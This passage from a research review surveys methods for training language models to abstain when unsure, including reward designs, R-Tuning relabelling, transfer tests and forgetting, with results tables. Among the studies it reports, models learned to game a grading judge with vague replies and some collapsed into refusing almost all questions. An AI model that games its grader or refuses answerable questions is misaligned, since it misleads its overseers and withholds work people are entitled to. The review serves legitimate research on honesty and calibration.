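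| Llama, CRAG from memory | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 |
| Llama, NQ from memory | 38.7 → 34.9 | 55.3 → 11.5 | 6.0 → 53.6 |
| Qwen, CRAG with web pages | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 12.6 → 32.3 |
| Qwen, CRAG from memory | 30.6 → 24.9 | 48.1 → 8.7 | 21.3 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, NQ from memory | 23.0 → 11.9 | 44.5 → 5.1 | 32.5 → 83.0 |

In these results, for each model, the worse the balance of right and wrong answers at the start, the more it abstained after training. Accuracy rose only where right answers initially outnumbered wrong ones. This is roughly what the reward should produce, since a model that is wrong more often than right, and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, scores best by always abstaining.

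The total collapse at a batch size of 64 is harder to explain. Wei and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate, but Qwen didn't collapse on CRAG even when answering from memory, although it started with far more wrong answers than right ones. The main remaining differences are the questions and the written reasoning, which may help a model work out what it knows. Training on the same questions with and without reasoning would test this.

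Wei and colleagues did produce a collapse when they replaced the model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model answered 3.6% of questions, all wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A strict checker presumably marks many correct answers as wrong, so groups that contained a correct answer would be scored as having only errors and abstentions. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation.

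### KARL's remedy

Gao and colleagues changed both the reward and the training schedule. If any of the eight replies to a question is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

In the first worked group, abstaining now counts as an error. The second group is unaffected, because the abstention still has an advantage of 1.73 after the division. The new reward therefore can't prevent the trap by itself. Llama trained with it from the start answered 36.0% of questions right and 14.0% wrong, and abstained on 50.0%, close to the results with the ordinary three-valued reward.

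The schedule deals with the second group. In the first half of training, half of the data uses a binary reward, under which groups without a correct answer have no effect, and the rest uses the new reward. After that, all the data uses the new reward. The initial mix is important because when the first half used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, since there were no abstentions left to reward.

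The table shows Llama's results as right / wrong / abstained. Only NQ was in the training data. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and BIG-Bench Hard contains various reasoning tasks.

| | Before training | Three-valued reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 |
| BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
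| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.3 / 33.6 / 2.1 | 53.4 / 18.5 / 28.1 | 62.5 / 26.2 / 11.3 |

The models also abstained on new subjects, and still did so too often. With the three-valued reward, accuracy fell by 17 points on biomedical questions and 11 points on the reasoning tasks. KARL avoided most of this loss. On BioASQ, it gave 18.7 more right answers per hundred questions than the three-valued model and 5.5 more wrong ones, which is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3.4 times the reward for a right one.

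TruthRL's Llama model transferred better. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the model was given documents from Wikipedia. Its right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%, its wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9%, and its abstentions rose from 6.4% to 32.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and abstentions rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, so it didn't start abstaining on problems it could solve.

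KARL's advantage comes partly from a lower threshold for answering. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of being right, and the other seven replies in the group are all answers. Before division by the standard deviation, the average reward is $2(1-p)^7 - 1$ for abstaining and $2p - 1$ for answering. Answering is therefore better when $p > (1-p)^7$, which happens when $p$ is above about 20%. The threshold for the three-valued reward with $L = 1$ is 50%. With groups of four, KARL's threshold rises to about 32%, and Gao and colleagues found more abstention with groups of that size (56.8%), as this predicts. However, increasing the group size from eight to sixteen made little difference.

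Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On NQ, Qwen trained with KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. With the three-valued reward, it got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong. At $L = 1$, KARL scores 2.1 and the three-valued model 6.8. Gao and colleagues rank KARL far ahead, but they use a reliability score that gives zero both to a model that is always wrong and to one that always abstains, so heavy abstention lowers the score sharply.

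The method also needs hard questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on just 0.5% of the NQ test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on solvable maths problems has the same weakness.

They also had to prevent the models from exploiting the grader. When a judge model labeled replies as correct, wrong or abstentions, the trained model learned to write vague replies, which the judge could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers now check for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and send only the remaining replies to the judge.

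### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call the three-valued reward "Reinforced Hesitation" in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained two small Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition problems from MATH and Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with a separate version for each of several penalties. They also tested the medical models on MedQA, whose long case descriptions were not in the training data. The table gives results as right / wrong / abstained.

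| Penalty $L$ | Threshold | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 47.5 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 | 42.8 / 32.8 / 24.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 | 18.9 / 7.1 / 74.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 | 4.8 / 0.8 / 94.4 |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On MedMCQA, where the model started at about 50% accuracy, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 18 points. At $L = 10$, the MATH model answered 62.9% of questions correctly, got 2.8% wrong, and abstained on 34.4%, but the medical model abstained on over 99% of both medical sets. That may be the best it could do, because the threshold for answering at $L = 10$ is 91%, and even the most selective medical model that still answered was right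 on only 87% of the MedMCQA questions it attempted.

Heavy abstention during training can be temporary. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With $L = 10$, abstention on the easier puzzles reached 97% around step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300, while abstention on the harder ones stayed above 95%. With $L = 20$, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

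The researchers tested the $L = 0$ model, which almost always answers, on the MATH problems that the other models avoided. It solved 33.6% of the problems that the $L = 1$ model usually abstained on, compared with 88.5% of all problems. The $L = 1$ model therefore missed some solvable problems, but 33.6% is below its 50% threshold, so abstaining on the whole set was still better than answering all of it. The $L = 0$ model solved 75.2% of the problems that the $L = 10$ model usually abstained on, which shows that a high penalty can suppress many correct answers.

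The $L = 1$ puzzle model sometimes abstained on puzzles it could solve on another attempt. When the researchers asked it again after it abstained, up to 64 times, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, which implies wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% gave reasons such as "This is taking too long".

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so the researchers also tried training one model on MATH with different penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

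### Raising the reward for abstaining

Developers can also keep the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining, $a$. Answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, so it earns more than abstaining when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MedMCQA with two models. Before training, with "I don't know" available as an option, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B got 44.8% right, 48.6% wrong and abstained on 6.6%, while Qwen-3-4B got 65.4% right, 27.3% wrong and abstained on 7.3%. The table shows the percentages right / wrong / abstained after training.

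| Reward $a$ | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of this. With four answer options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so at $a = -0.5$ abstaining is never better than guessing. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, just below the threshold at $a = 0$ and far below it at $a = 0.3$. Qwen was right on 71%, above every threshold in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's collapse is clear.

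On the MATH dataset, Granite had the opposite problem. It abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training with $a = -0.25$, it answered every problem, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on medical questions, with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", before reinforcement learning with $a = -0.5$. This raised abstention on MATH to 39%, with 35% right and 26% wrong. Correct answers fell by 31 percentage points and errors by only 8, so the abstaining model scores higher than the one that always answers only if the penalty for an error is above about 3.9.

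Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward and concluded that 0 was best. They scored models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains for. With a reward of 0.5, their Llama model answered 50.5% of questions correctly and 15.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 33.7%. At $L = 3$, that model scores 3.1, compared with −1.6 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

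### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but rewards it for stating an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR. As Wei and colleagues summarise it, a model that states confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, earns $1 - (1-c)^2$ if its answer is correct and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

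$$p - \big[\,p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\,\big].$$

The expected reward is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average if it reports 30% confidence, but −0.27 if it reports 90%. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the reward favors accuracy as well as calibration.

Even a very unlikely answer earns slightly more than zero if the model states its confidence correctly, so this reward never teaches it to withhold an answer. Wei and colleagues object that such a model will still give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. It will, but a false answer marked as 5% likely isn't really presented as fact. The user or developer can also hide answers below a chosen confidence and change the cut-off without retraining the model.

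Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained their own RLCR-style model. For each penalty, they discarded that model's answers with confidence below the abstention threshold and compared the results with those of the model trained for that penalty. The table shows how often each approach was right, was wrong, or abstained.

| Penalty $L$ | Confidence with a cut-off | Trained to abstain |
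|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 |

A perfectly calibrated model would lose nothing by using a cut-off. Scored as right answers minus $L$ times wrong ones, the single confidence model stayed within five points per hundred questions of the specialised models for penalties up to 5, but fell about 19 points behind at $L = 10$, where the 91% cut-off excluded many correct answers to which the model had given a lower confidence. The results for $L = 2$ and $L = 5$ were nearly identical, presumably because the model rarely stated a confidence between 67% and 83%.

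### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

The rewards so far are mainly for questions a model can't answer reliably. *Abstain-R1* deals with faulty questions by applying reinforcement learning to the altered maths problems from SUM. About 30% of the questions have no answer. For these, Liang and colleagues give a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small checking model classes the reply as identifying what is missing. A definite answer gets nothing. On a sound question, a correct answer gets 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

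This penalizes over-abstention. Suppose a model estimates that it has a 50% chance of solving a problem if the problem is sound. Under the simpler reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, which introduced the SUM problems, it should abstain if it estimates more than a 33% chance of a fault. Under Liang and colleagues' reward, the threshold is 60% if the model can explain what is missing and 83% if it can't. The extra reward for a correct explanation therefore also encourages the model to abstain only when it has found a specific fault.

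On a sound question, though, a group with three wrong answers and one abstention now has rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1. The abstention is the worst reply in the group, whereas the ordinary three-valued reward would make it the best. Training on sound questions therefore can't push the model into the abstention trap, but it teaches the model to guess when a problem is too hard.

Before reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples from *AbstentionBench* datasets, covering subjects from medicine to ethics. Their main test draws on the same datasets, so it provides little evidence about transfer. They also tested on SelfAware, again using only its unanswerable questions, and on Abstain-QA, which includes answerable questions and so can reveal over-abstention.

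## Fine-tuning models to admit ignorance, and tests on new tasks

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler way to teach abstention than reinforcement learning. The developer decides beforehand which questions the model can't answer and writes an admission of uncertainty into the training examples for those questions. No training set covers everything users ask, so the method is only useful if the model also admits ignorance about subjects it wasn't trained on.

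### How R-Tuning relabels questions

An early version of the method came from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, since every example ends in a correct answer, whether or not the model learned that answer in pretraining. Their method works as follows:

1. The pretrained model answers each training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the key. Questions it got right form a "certain" set and the rest an "uncertain" set.
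3. Every example keeps its correct answer, followed by a question asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge. The reply is "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on all the examples, going through them once.

The resulting model answers every question and then states whether it is sure. A variant, R-Tuning-R, comes closer to abstention by replacing each answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases, such as "I'm not sure" or "It is impossible to know".

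Some of these phrases are false. When the researchers asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the variant replied that it was impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris. A user who believed the reply would stop looking for the answer. The phrases come from earlier work on questions that nobody can answer, so the training data confuses what the model doesn't know with what nobody can know.

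### Results on unfamiliar subjects

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of questions. ParaRel covers simple facts about people, companies and places, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects. They trained three models from 2023, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, on half of the subjects in each set and tested them on both halves.

The table gives results for the unfamiliar subjects, calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates. It assumes that the ordinary models answered everything.

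| | Ordinary fine-tuning, right / wrong | R-Tuning-R, right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 38.7 / 61.3 | 18.0 / 22.8 / 59.2 |
| ParaRel, 7B | 43.4 / 56.6 | 19.5 / 8.6 / 71.9 |
| ParaRel, 13B | 41.8 / 58.2 | 23.0 / 7.2 / 69.8 |
| MMLU, 3B | 23.9 / 76.1 | 0.6 / 1.8 / 97.6 |
| MMLU, 7B | 38.6 / 61.4 | 7.2 / 5.8 / 87.0 |
| MMLU, 13B | 51.2 / 48.8 | 32.5 / 15.8 / 51.7 |

Abstaining clearly carried over to new subjects. On ParaRel, the 13B model gave 51 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones per hundred questions. This is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.37 times the credit for a right one.

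The models' ability to choose when to abstain carried over less evenly. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the 3B model got 82.8% of its attempted questions right, compared with 60.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on all questions. On unfamiliar subjects, the figures were 44.0% and 38.7%. The 3B model still abstained about as often, but it lost most of the gain in accuracy. The two larger models kept the gain, with the 13B model getting 76.1% of its attempted questions right on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

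The 13B model also seems to have abstained more often on questions it couldn't answer before fine-tuning. The pretrained model could answer 69% of the unfamiliar questions that the fine-tuned model attempted, compared with 34% of all the unfamiliar questions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the main version on five datasets together and tested it on a sixth, HaluEval. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The 13B model scored 80.4, compared with 75.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the smaller models gained less than two points. They concluded that declining to answer is a "meta-skill" that a model can learn once and apply to any task.

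That conclusion is stronger than these results support. HaluEval's questions come with a passage and often compare two people or things, much like those in HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets. Even on test questions from the training datasets, the 7B model did worse on three of the five than a model given ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested three sets of unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented animal called a Leogoteo lives. Models trained with R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of these, compared with 1% to 35% for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Like the SelfAware test of maths-trained models, this test included no answerable questions. Models trained with R-Tuning-R declined over half of the *answerable* questions in every row of the table above, so some of their high rate on unanswerable ones presumably reflects a general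 tendency to decline questions.

### Feng and colleagues' transfer test

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reached a much less optimistic conclusion with nearly the same method. Each model answered a set of training questions, and the researchers kept its correct answers and replaced its wrong ones with "sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to answer this question". This was one of 11 existing methods they compared with their own proposals, in which several models check one another's answers.

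When training and test questions came from the same dataset, fine-tuning was one of the strongest existing methods. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) made the right decision about whether to answer 75.1% of the time, the best result of any method. The share of right decisions, called abstain accuracy, fell by as much as 33.8% when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, or used training data made for one model on a different model.

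Part of this failure is easy to explain, because labels made for one model are often wrong for another that knows different things.

Changing the dataset also changes how often abstaining is right, which can lower abstain accuracy even if the model behaves the same way. Mistral-7B, one of the three models tested, got only about 10% of questions right on Knowledge Crosswords, a set of linked factual puzzles, when it answered nearly all of them. On MMLU, it got about half right. A model that learned from the puzzles to abstain on every question, regardless of its uncertainty, would therefore score about 90% on the puzzles and about 50% on MMLU.

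Feng and colleagues report that fine-tuning on Knowledge Crosswords led the model to abstain on every question, which they attribute to the large share of abstentions in the training data. Balancing the examples may be enough to fix this, although a balanced training set still gives the model no information about how hard the next user's questions will be.

### Learning which questions look hard

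Feng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models rely on patterns in the training questions. For instance, a model could learn to abstain from questions about birthplaces, which it usually gets wrong, and answer questions about native languages, which it usually gets right, without using its confidence in each answer. This would work well on new questions of the same kinds but poorly on others.

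They did not test this explanation. It predicts the 3B model's results on ParaRel, where the model kept abstaining on new subjects but lost most of its ability to pick the right questions to abstain on. The larger models' results suggest instead that those models learned something about their own knowledge. Both may happen, and larger models may have a clearer internal signal of uncertainty to learn from.

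Noise in the labels would push a model towards surface patterns, and R-Tuning's labels are noisy on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

The pretrained LLaMA-13B got 41.4% of the MMLU questions in the training subjects right, which gives $k \approx 22\%$. On this simple picture, the other 19.5 points were lucky guesses, so nearly half of the examples marked "I am sure" were questions the model didn't know. OpenLLaMA-3B's accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, so its labels would be almost pure luck and would teach it little about what it knew.

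In another variant, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each training question ten times and marked the half with the least consistent answers as uncertain. This needs no answer key, and it fixes the share of "unsure" examples at 50%, which prevents the imbalance that Feng and colleagues ran into. Average precision on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects improved by 2 to 4 points for all three models, but on unfamiliar MMLU subjects it improved only for the smallest model.

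### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it knows. The main version of R-Tuning trains the model on correct answers to questions it got wrong, each followed by "I am unsure". If the model learns those answers, the training teaches it to doubt facts it can now recall.

Gekhman and colleagues showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that models fine-tuned on new facts also begin to forget old ones, getting questions wrong that they used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B in several ways to find facts it always got right and facts it never got right, and trained it on 8,000 of each. They then tested it on other facts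 that it had got right before training.

Accuracy on those other facts reached 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. As it then memorised the new facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the training data contained only facts the model had already learned, accuracy ended at 96%.

By the end of the first of these runs, the model could recall about 95% of the facts that had been new to it, but it scored 15 points lower on facts it used to know. Labels made before training would have marked some facts as unknown that the model had since learned, and some as known that it had since forgotten. R-Tuning probably avoided most of this problem by going through its data only once, since the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment came later. A developer who trained for longer to strengthen the habit of abstaining would have the same problem.

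Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the forgetting. When they updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, it could still learn the format but learned almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%. When they used self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from a copy of itself saved early in fine-tuning, it learned nearly all of the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Both methods should keep R-Tuning's "I am sure" labels accurate for longer, although the researchers measured forgetting and not abstention.

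Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem because it rewards or penalises the answers a model gives at that point in training. This may help explain why the models in *TruthRL* and *KARL* still abstained at least somewhat selectively on new datasets.

### Unfamiliar facts and the habit of answering

The FLAME pilot suggested that fine-tuning can cause hallucination more directly, because training a model to state facts it never learned teaches it to make up claims.

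Katie Kang and colleagues tested this idea in the 2024 paper *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the replies paired with unfamiliar examples in its training. The model made up definite answers if those examples contained definite answers, but replied "I don't know" if the researchers had changed the answers to that. On this account, R-Tuning changes the right examples, and the model should learn to admit ignorance on any question that is unfamiliar to it.

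Kaplan and colleagues' explanation of forgetting seems at first to contradict this. They taught models up to a million invented facts, using realistic names in one set and random identifiers in the other. A model that learned from the realistic set that "Bergadena" is in Greece became more likely to misplace real cities such as Milan, while the random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. If the harm came from a general habit of asserting things, both sets should have done similar damage, so they conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones.

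But this experiment only tested the model on facts it used to know, so it could not show whether the model had become more willing to guess about facts it never knew. That could happen even if the model had forgotten nothing. A developer may have to deal with both interference, which explains wrong answers to questions the model could once answer, and the learned habit of guessing, which explains wrong answers to questions it never could.

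### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined the features, or patterns of internal activity, behind particular replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer were active by default. When a question named a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed these default features and the model answered. The default features stayed active for the invented name Michael Batkin, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

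This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Probably his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

If fine-tuning on admissions of ignorance builds a switch like this one, it would work as well for an unknown chemist as for an unknown footballer. It would also work for invented creatures, and models trained with R-Tuning declined at least 96% of the questions about invented things. But the model would guess at obscure facts about famous people, and it might needlessly abstain on easy questions about obscure people. A transfer test could check for this by varying the fame of the subject and the difficulty of the fact separately.

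This goes some way beyond the evidence. The study traced a small number of prompts in one finished model and did not establish which stage of training produced the default.

### Rewriting one reply in forty

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, approached the question from the training data, by asking which fine-tuning examples make a model abstain. They collected 300 questions that call for abstention, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false premise. With $f$ as the average log-probability of suitable abstaining replies, they scored each training example $z$ by

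$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the training loss on that example and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. The score estimates how much $f$ would rise if the example counted slightly more in training.

In one high-scoring example, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. In a low-scoring example, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply compared them anyway.

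The researchers changed the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of the examples and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention recall, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their replies worked much better, raising recall when the new replies abstained and lowering it when they answered. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

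So filtering out confident answers to doubtful questions isn't enough, because the rest of the data still teaches the model to answer. The model also needs to see what to say instead. This supports the relabelling in R-Tuning and fits Kang and colleagues' account. However, when the researchers rewrote high-scoring examples, they often saw a large early change that shrank as fine-tuning continued. Their main test used questions with no known answer, so it is less informative about facts that a particular model happens not to know.

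### One preference method, three models

Even with the same training data, the result can depend heavily on the model. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 examples to train three models that take both images and text, and tested them on 900 questions about different images. The questions came from MoHoBench, a set of questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image, for example because they are vague or assume something the image doesn't show.

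The table shows how often each model declined to answer, in percent. ORPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train models on pairs of better and worse replies.

| | Before training | Fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 38.9 |

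DPO raised abstention by 54 points in the Qwen model but by less than 5 in InternVL3-8B. The starting rates don't explain this, because InternVL3-8B began with a higher rate than InternVL3-2B and gained much less.

Fine-tuning gave similar results in all three models, and so did ORPO, which includes ordinary fine-tuning on the better reply. DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two replies. A model can widen that gap by making the worse reply less likely, without making the abstention likely enough to be the reply it gives. This may partly explain the difference between DPO and the other two methods, though Suresh and colleagues did not test it.

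When instructed to decline if the image contained too little evidence, InternVL3-8B without DPO training declined 65.4% of the questions, over twice as many as the DPO-trained version did without the instruction. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered abstention by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised it by about 15 in Qwen.

Models with high rates of declining sometimes refused and attempted an answer in the same reply. This happened in up to 30.8% of replies from the fine-tuned InternVL3-2B and up to 24.1% of replies from the Qwen model after DPO. Such replies might be sensible hedges or hallucinations with a disclaimer added.

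To check for over-abstention, the researchers asked the trained models to explain what was in each of the 176 test images, and none ever declined. This rules out a model that declines everything, but not one that declines every specific question about an image. A fairer test would have paired each unanswerable question with a similar one that could be answered from the image.

### Illogical medical requests

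One of the clearest cases of successful transfer is in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 paper in npj Digital Medicine by Shan Chen and colleagues. They gave language models nonsensical requests, such as writing a note to warn people about new side effects of Tylenol and tell them to take acetaminophen instead. The two are the same drug, and the models could match the names when asked. Most complied anyway, and the GPT models did so every time.

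The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on examples that rejected such requests about drugs. Afterwards, both models rejected nearly all requests with the same flaw in other areas, including singers, writers and places, and their scores on general benchmarks changed little.

This was probably an easier transfer than the one R-Tuning is meant to achieve. The flaw was always that two names referred to one thing, and the models already had the knowledge to detect it. Fine-tuning only had to train them to use that knowledge before complying. The reasoning models that detected missing information in maths problems but answered anyway had a similar fault, and a small intervention corrected much of it. As with other faulty questions, success here is weak evidence that a model would learn to recognise gaps in its own memory.

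### Weaker safety refusals

Making a model more truthful may also weaken its safety refusals. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested two published techniques that adjust a model's internal activity while it writes to make its answers more truthful. Both raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on TruthfulQA but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

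The researchers think this happens because hallucination and safety refusal share some components inside the model. They found a notable overlap between the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that contribute to false answers and those that contribute to refusals. Weakening the first group therefore weakens some of the second. They think the same thing happens in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which other researchers had already found to erode safety refusals.

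The overlap is plausible, but the size of the effect depended on the strength of the adjustment. In a further experiment with a single adjustable direction, small adjustments changed little in either TruthfulQA accuracy or compliance with harmful requests. The adjustment that raised accuracy most, from 14.4% to 26.1%, also led the model to comply with most of the harmful requests. An adjustment that large might disrupt many behaviors at once, whether or not they share components. Suresh and colleagues addressed a similar concern in their own study by comparing their adjustment with a random one of the same strength.

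These experiments pushed models towards correct answers, which may well involve withholding less. None trained a model to say "I don't know", and such training could have the opposite effect, making a model decline more requests of every kind. In what models write, refusals due to ignorance are at least fairly distinct from refusals for safety. When the untrained models in Suresh and colleagues' study declined image questions, they hardly ever gave safety as the reason, even when the prompt included an instruction about harmful requests.

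Mahmoud and colleagues separate the features a model uses for refusing from those linked to hallucination, then fine-tune the model without changing the refusal features. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions this way, the model complied with under 1% of the harmful requests in both safety tests, about the same as before training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised this to between 9% and 10%. However, the model's score on one TruthfulQA measure rose only from 34.8% to 36.5% with their method, so it has yet to preserve safety refusals while greatly reducing hallucination.

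## Requests for advice, reassurance or a definite verdict

A model that admits its limits when someone asks a neutral question may not admit them when a manager wants a recommendation or a doctor demands a number. Three experiments from 2026 tested already trained models in different settings and found large shifts in how often the models admitted what they did not know or could not do. A common explanation is that training for helpfulness makes models give people the reply they seem to want. None of the three varied the training, so they can't test this explanation, but a few other experiments can.

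### Causal warnings in academic and practical prompts

Companies that become faster after adopting AI may have reorganised their work at the same time, so AI may not be the reason. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models point this out. The experiment had six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, each written in Japanese both as an academic question and as a request for practical advice. Four models answered every prompt ten times, in separate sessions.

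Claude Opus 4.7 graded the replies from 0 to 3. A reply counted as keeping "causal caution" if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as a third factor behind both trends. A vague "please consider carefully" scored 1. Okumura graded 50 of Opus's own practical replies blind and agreed with the automatic score on 90% of them.

The table shows the percentage of replies that kept their caution. The last column comes from a second run with similar starting rates, in which Okumura followed each practical reply with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

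| | Academic | Practical | Practical, after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Okumura concludes that the models were able to give the warning but that requests for advice suppressed it.

### Figures missing from the practical prompts

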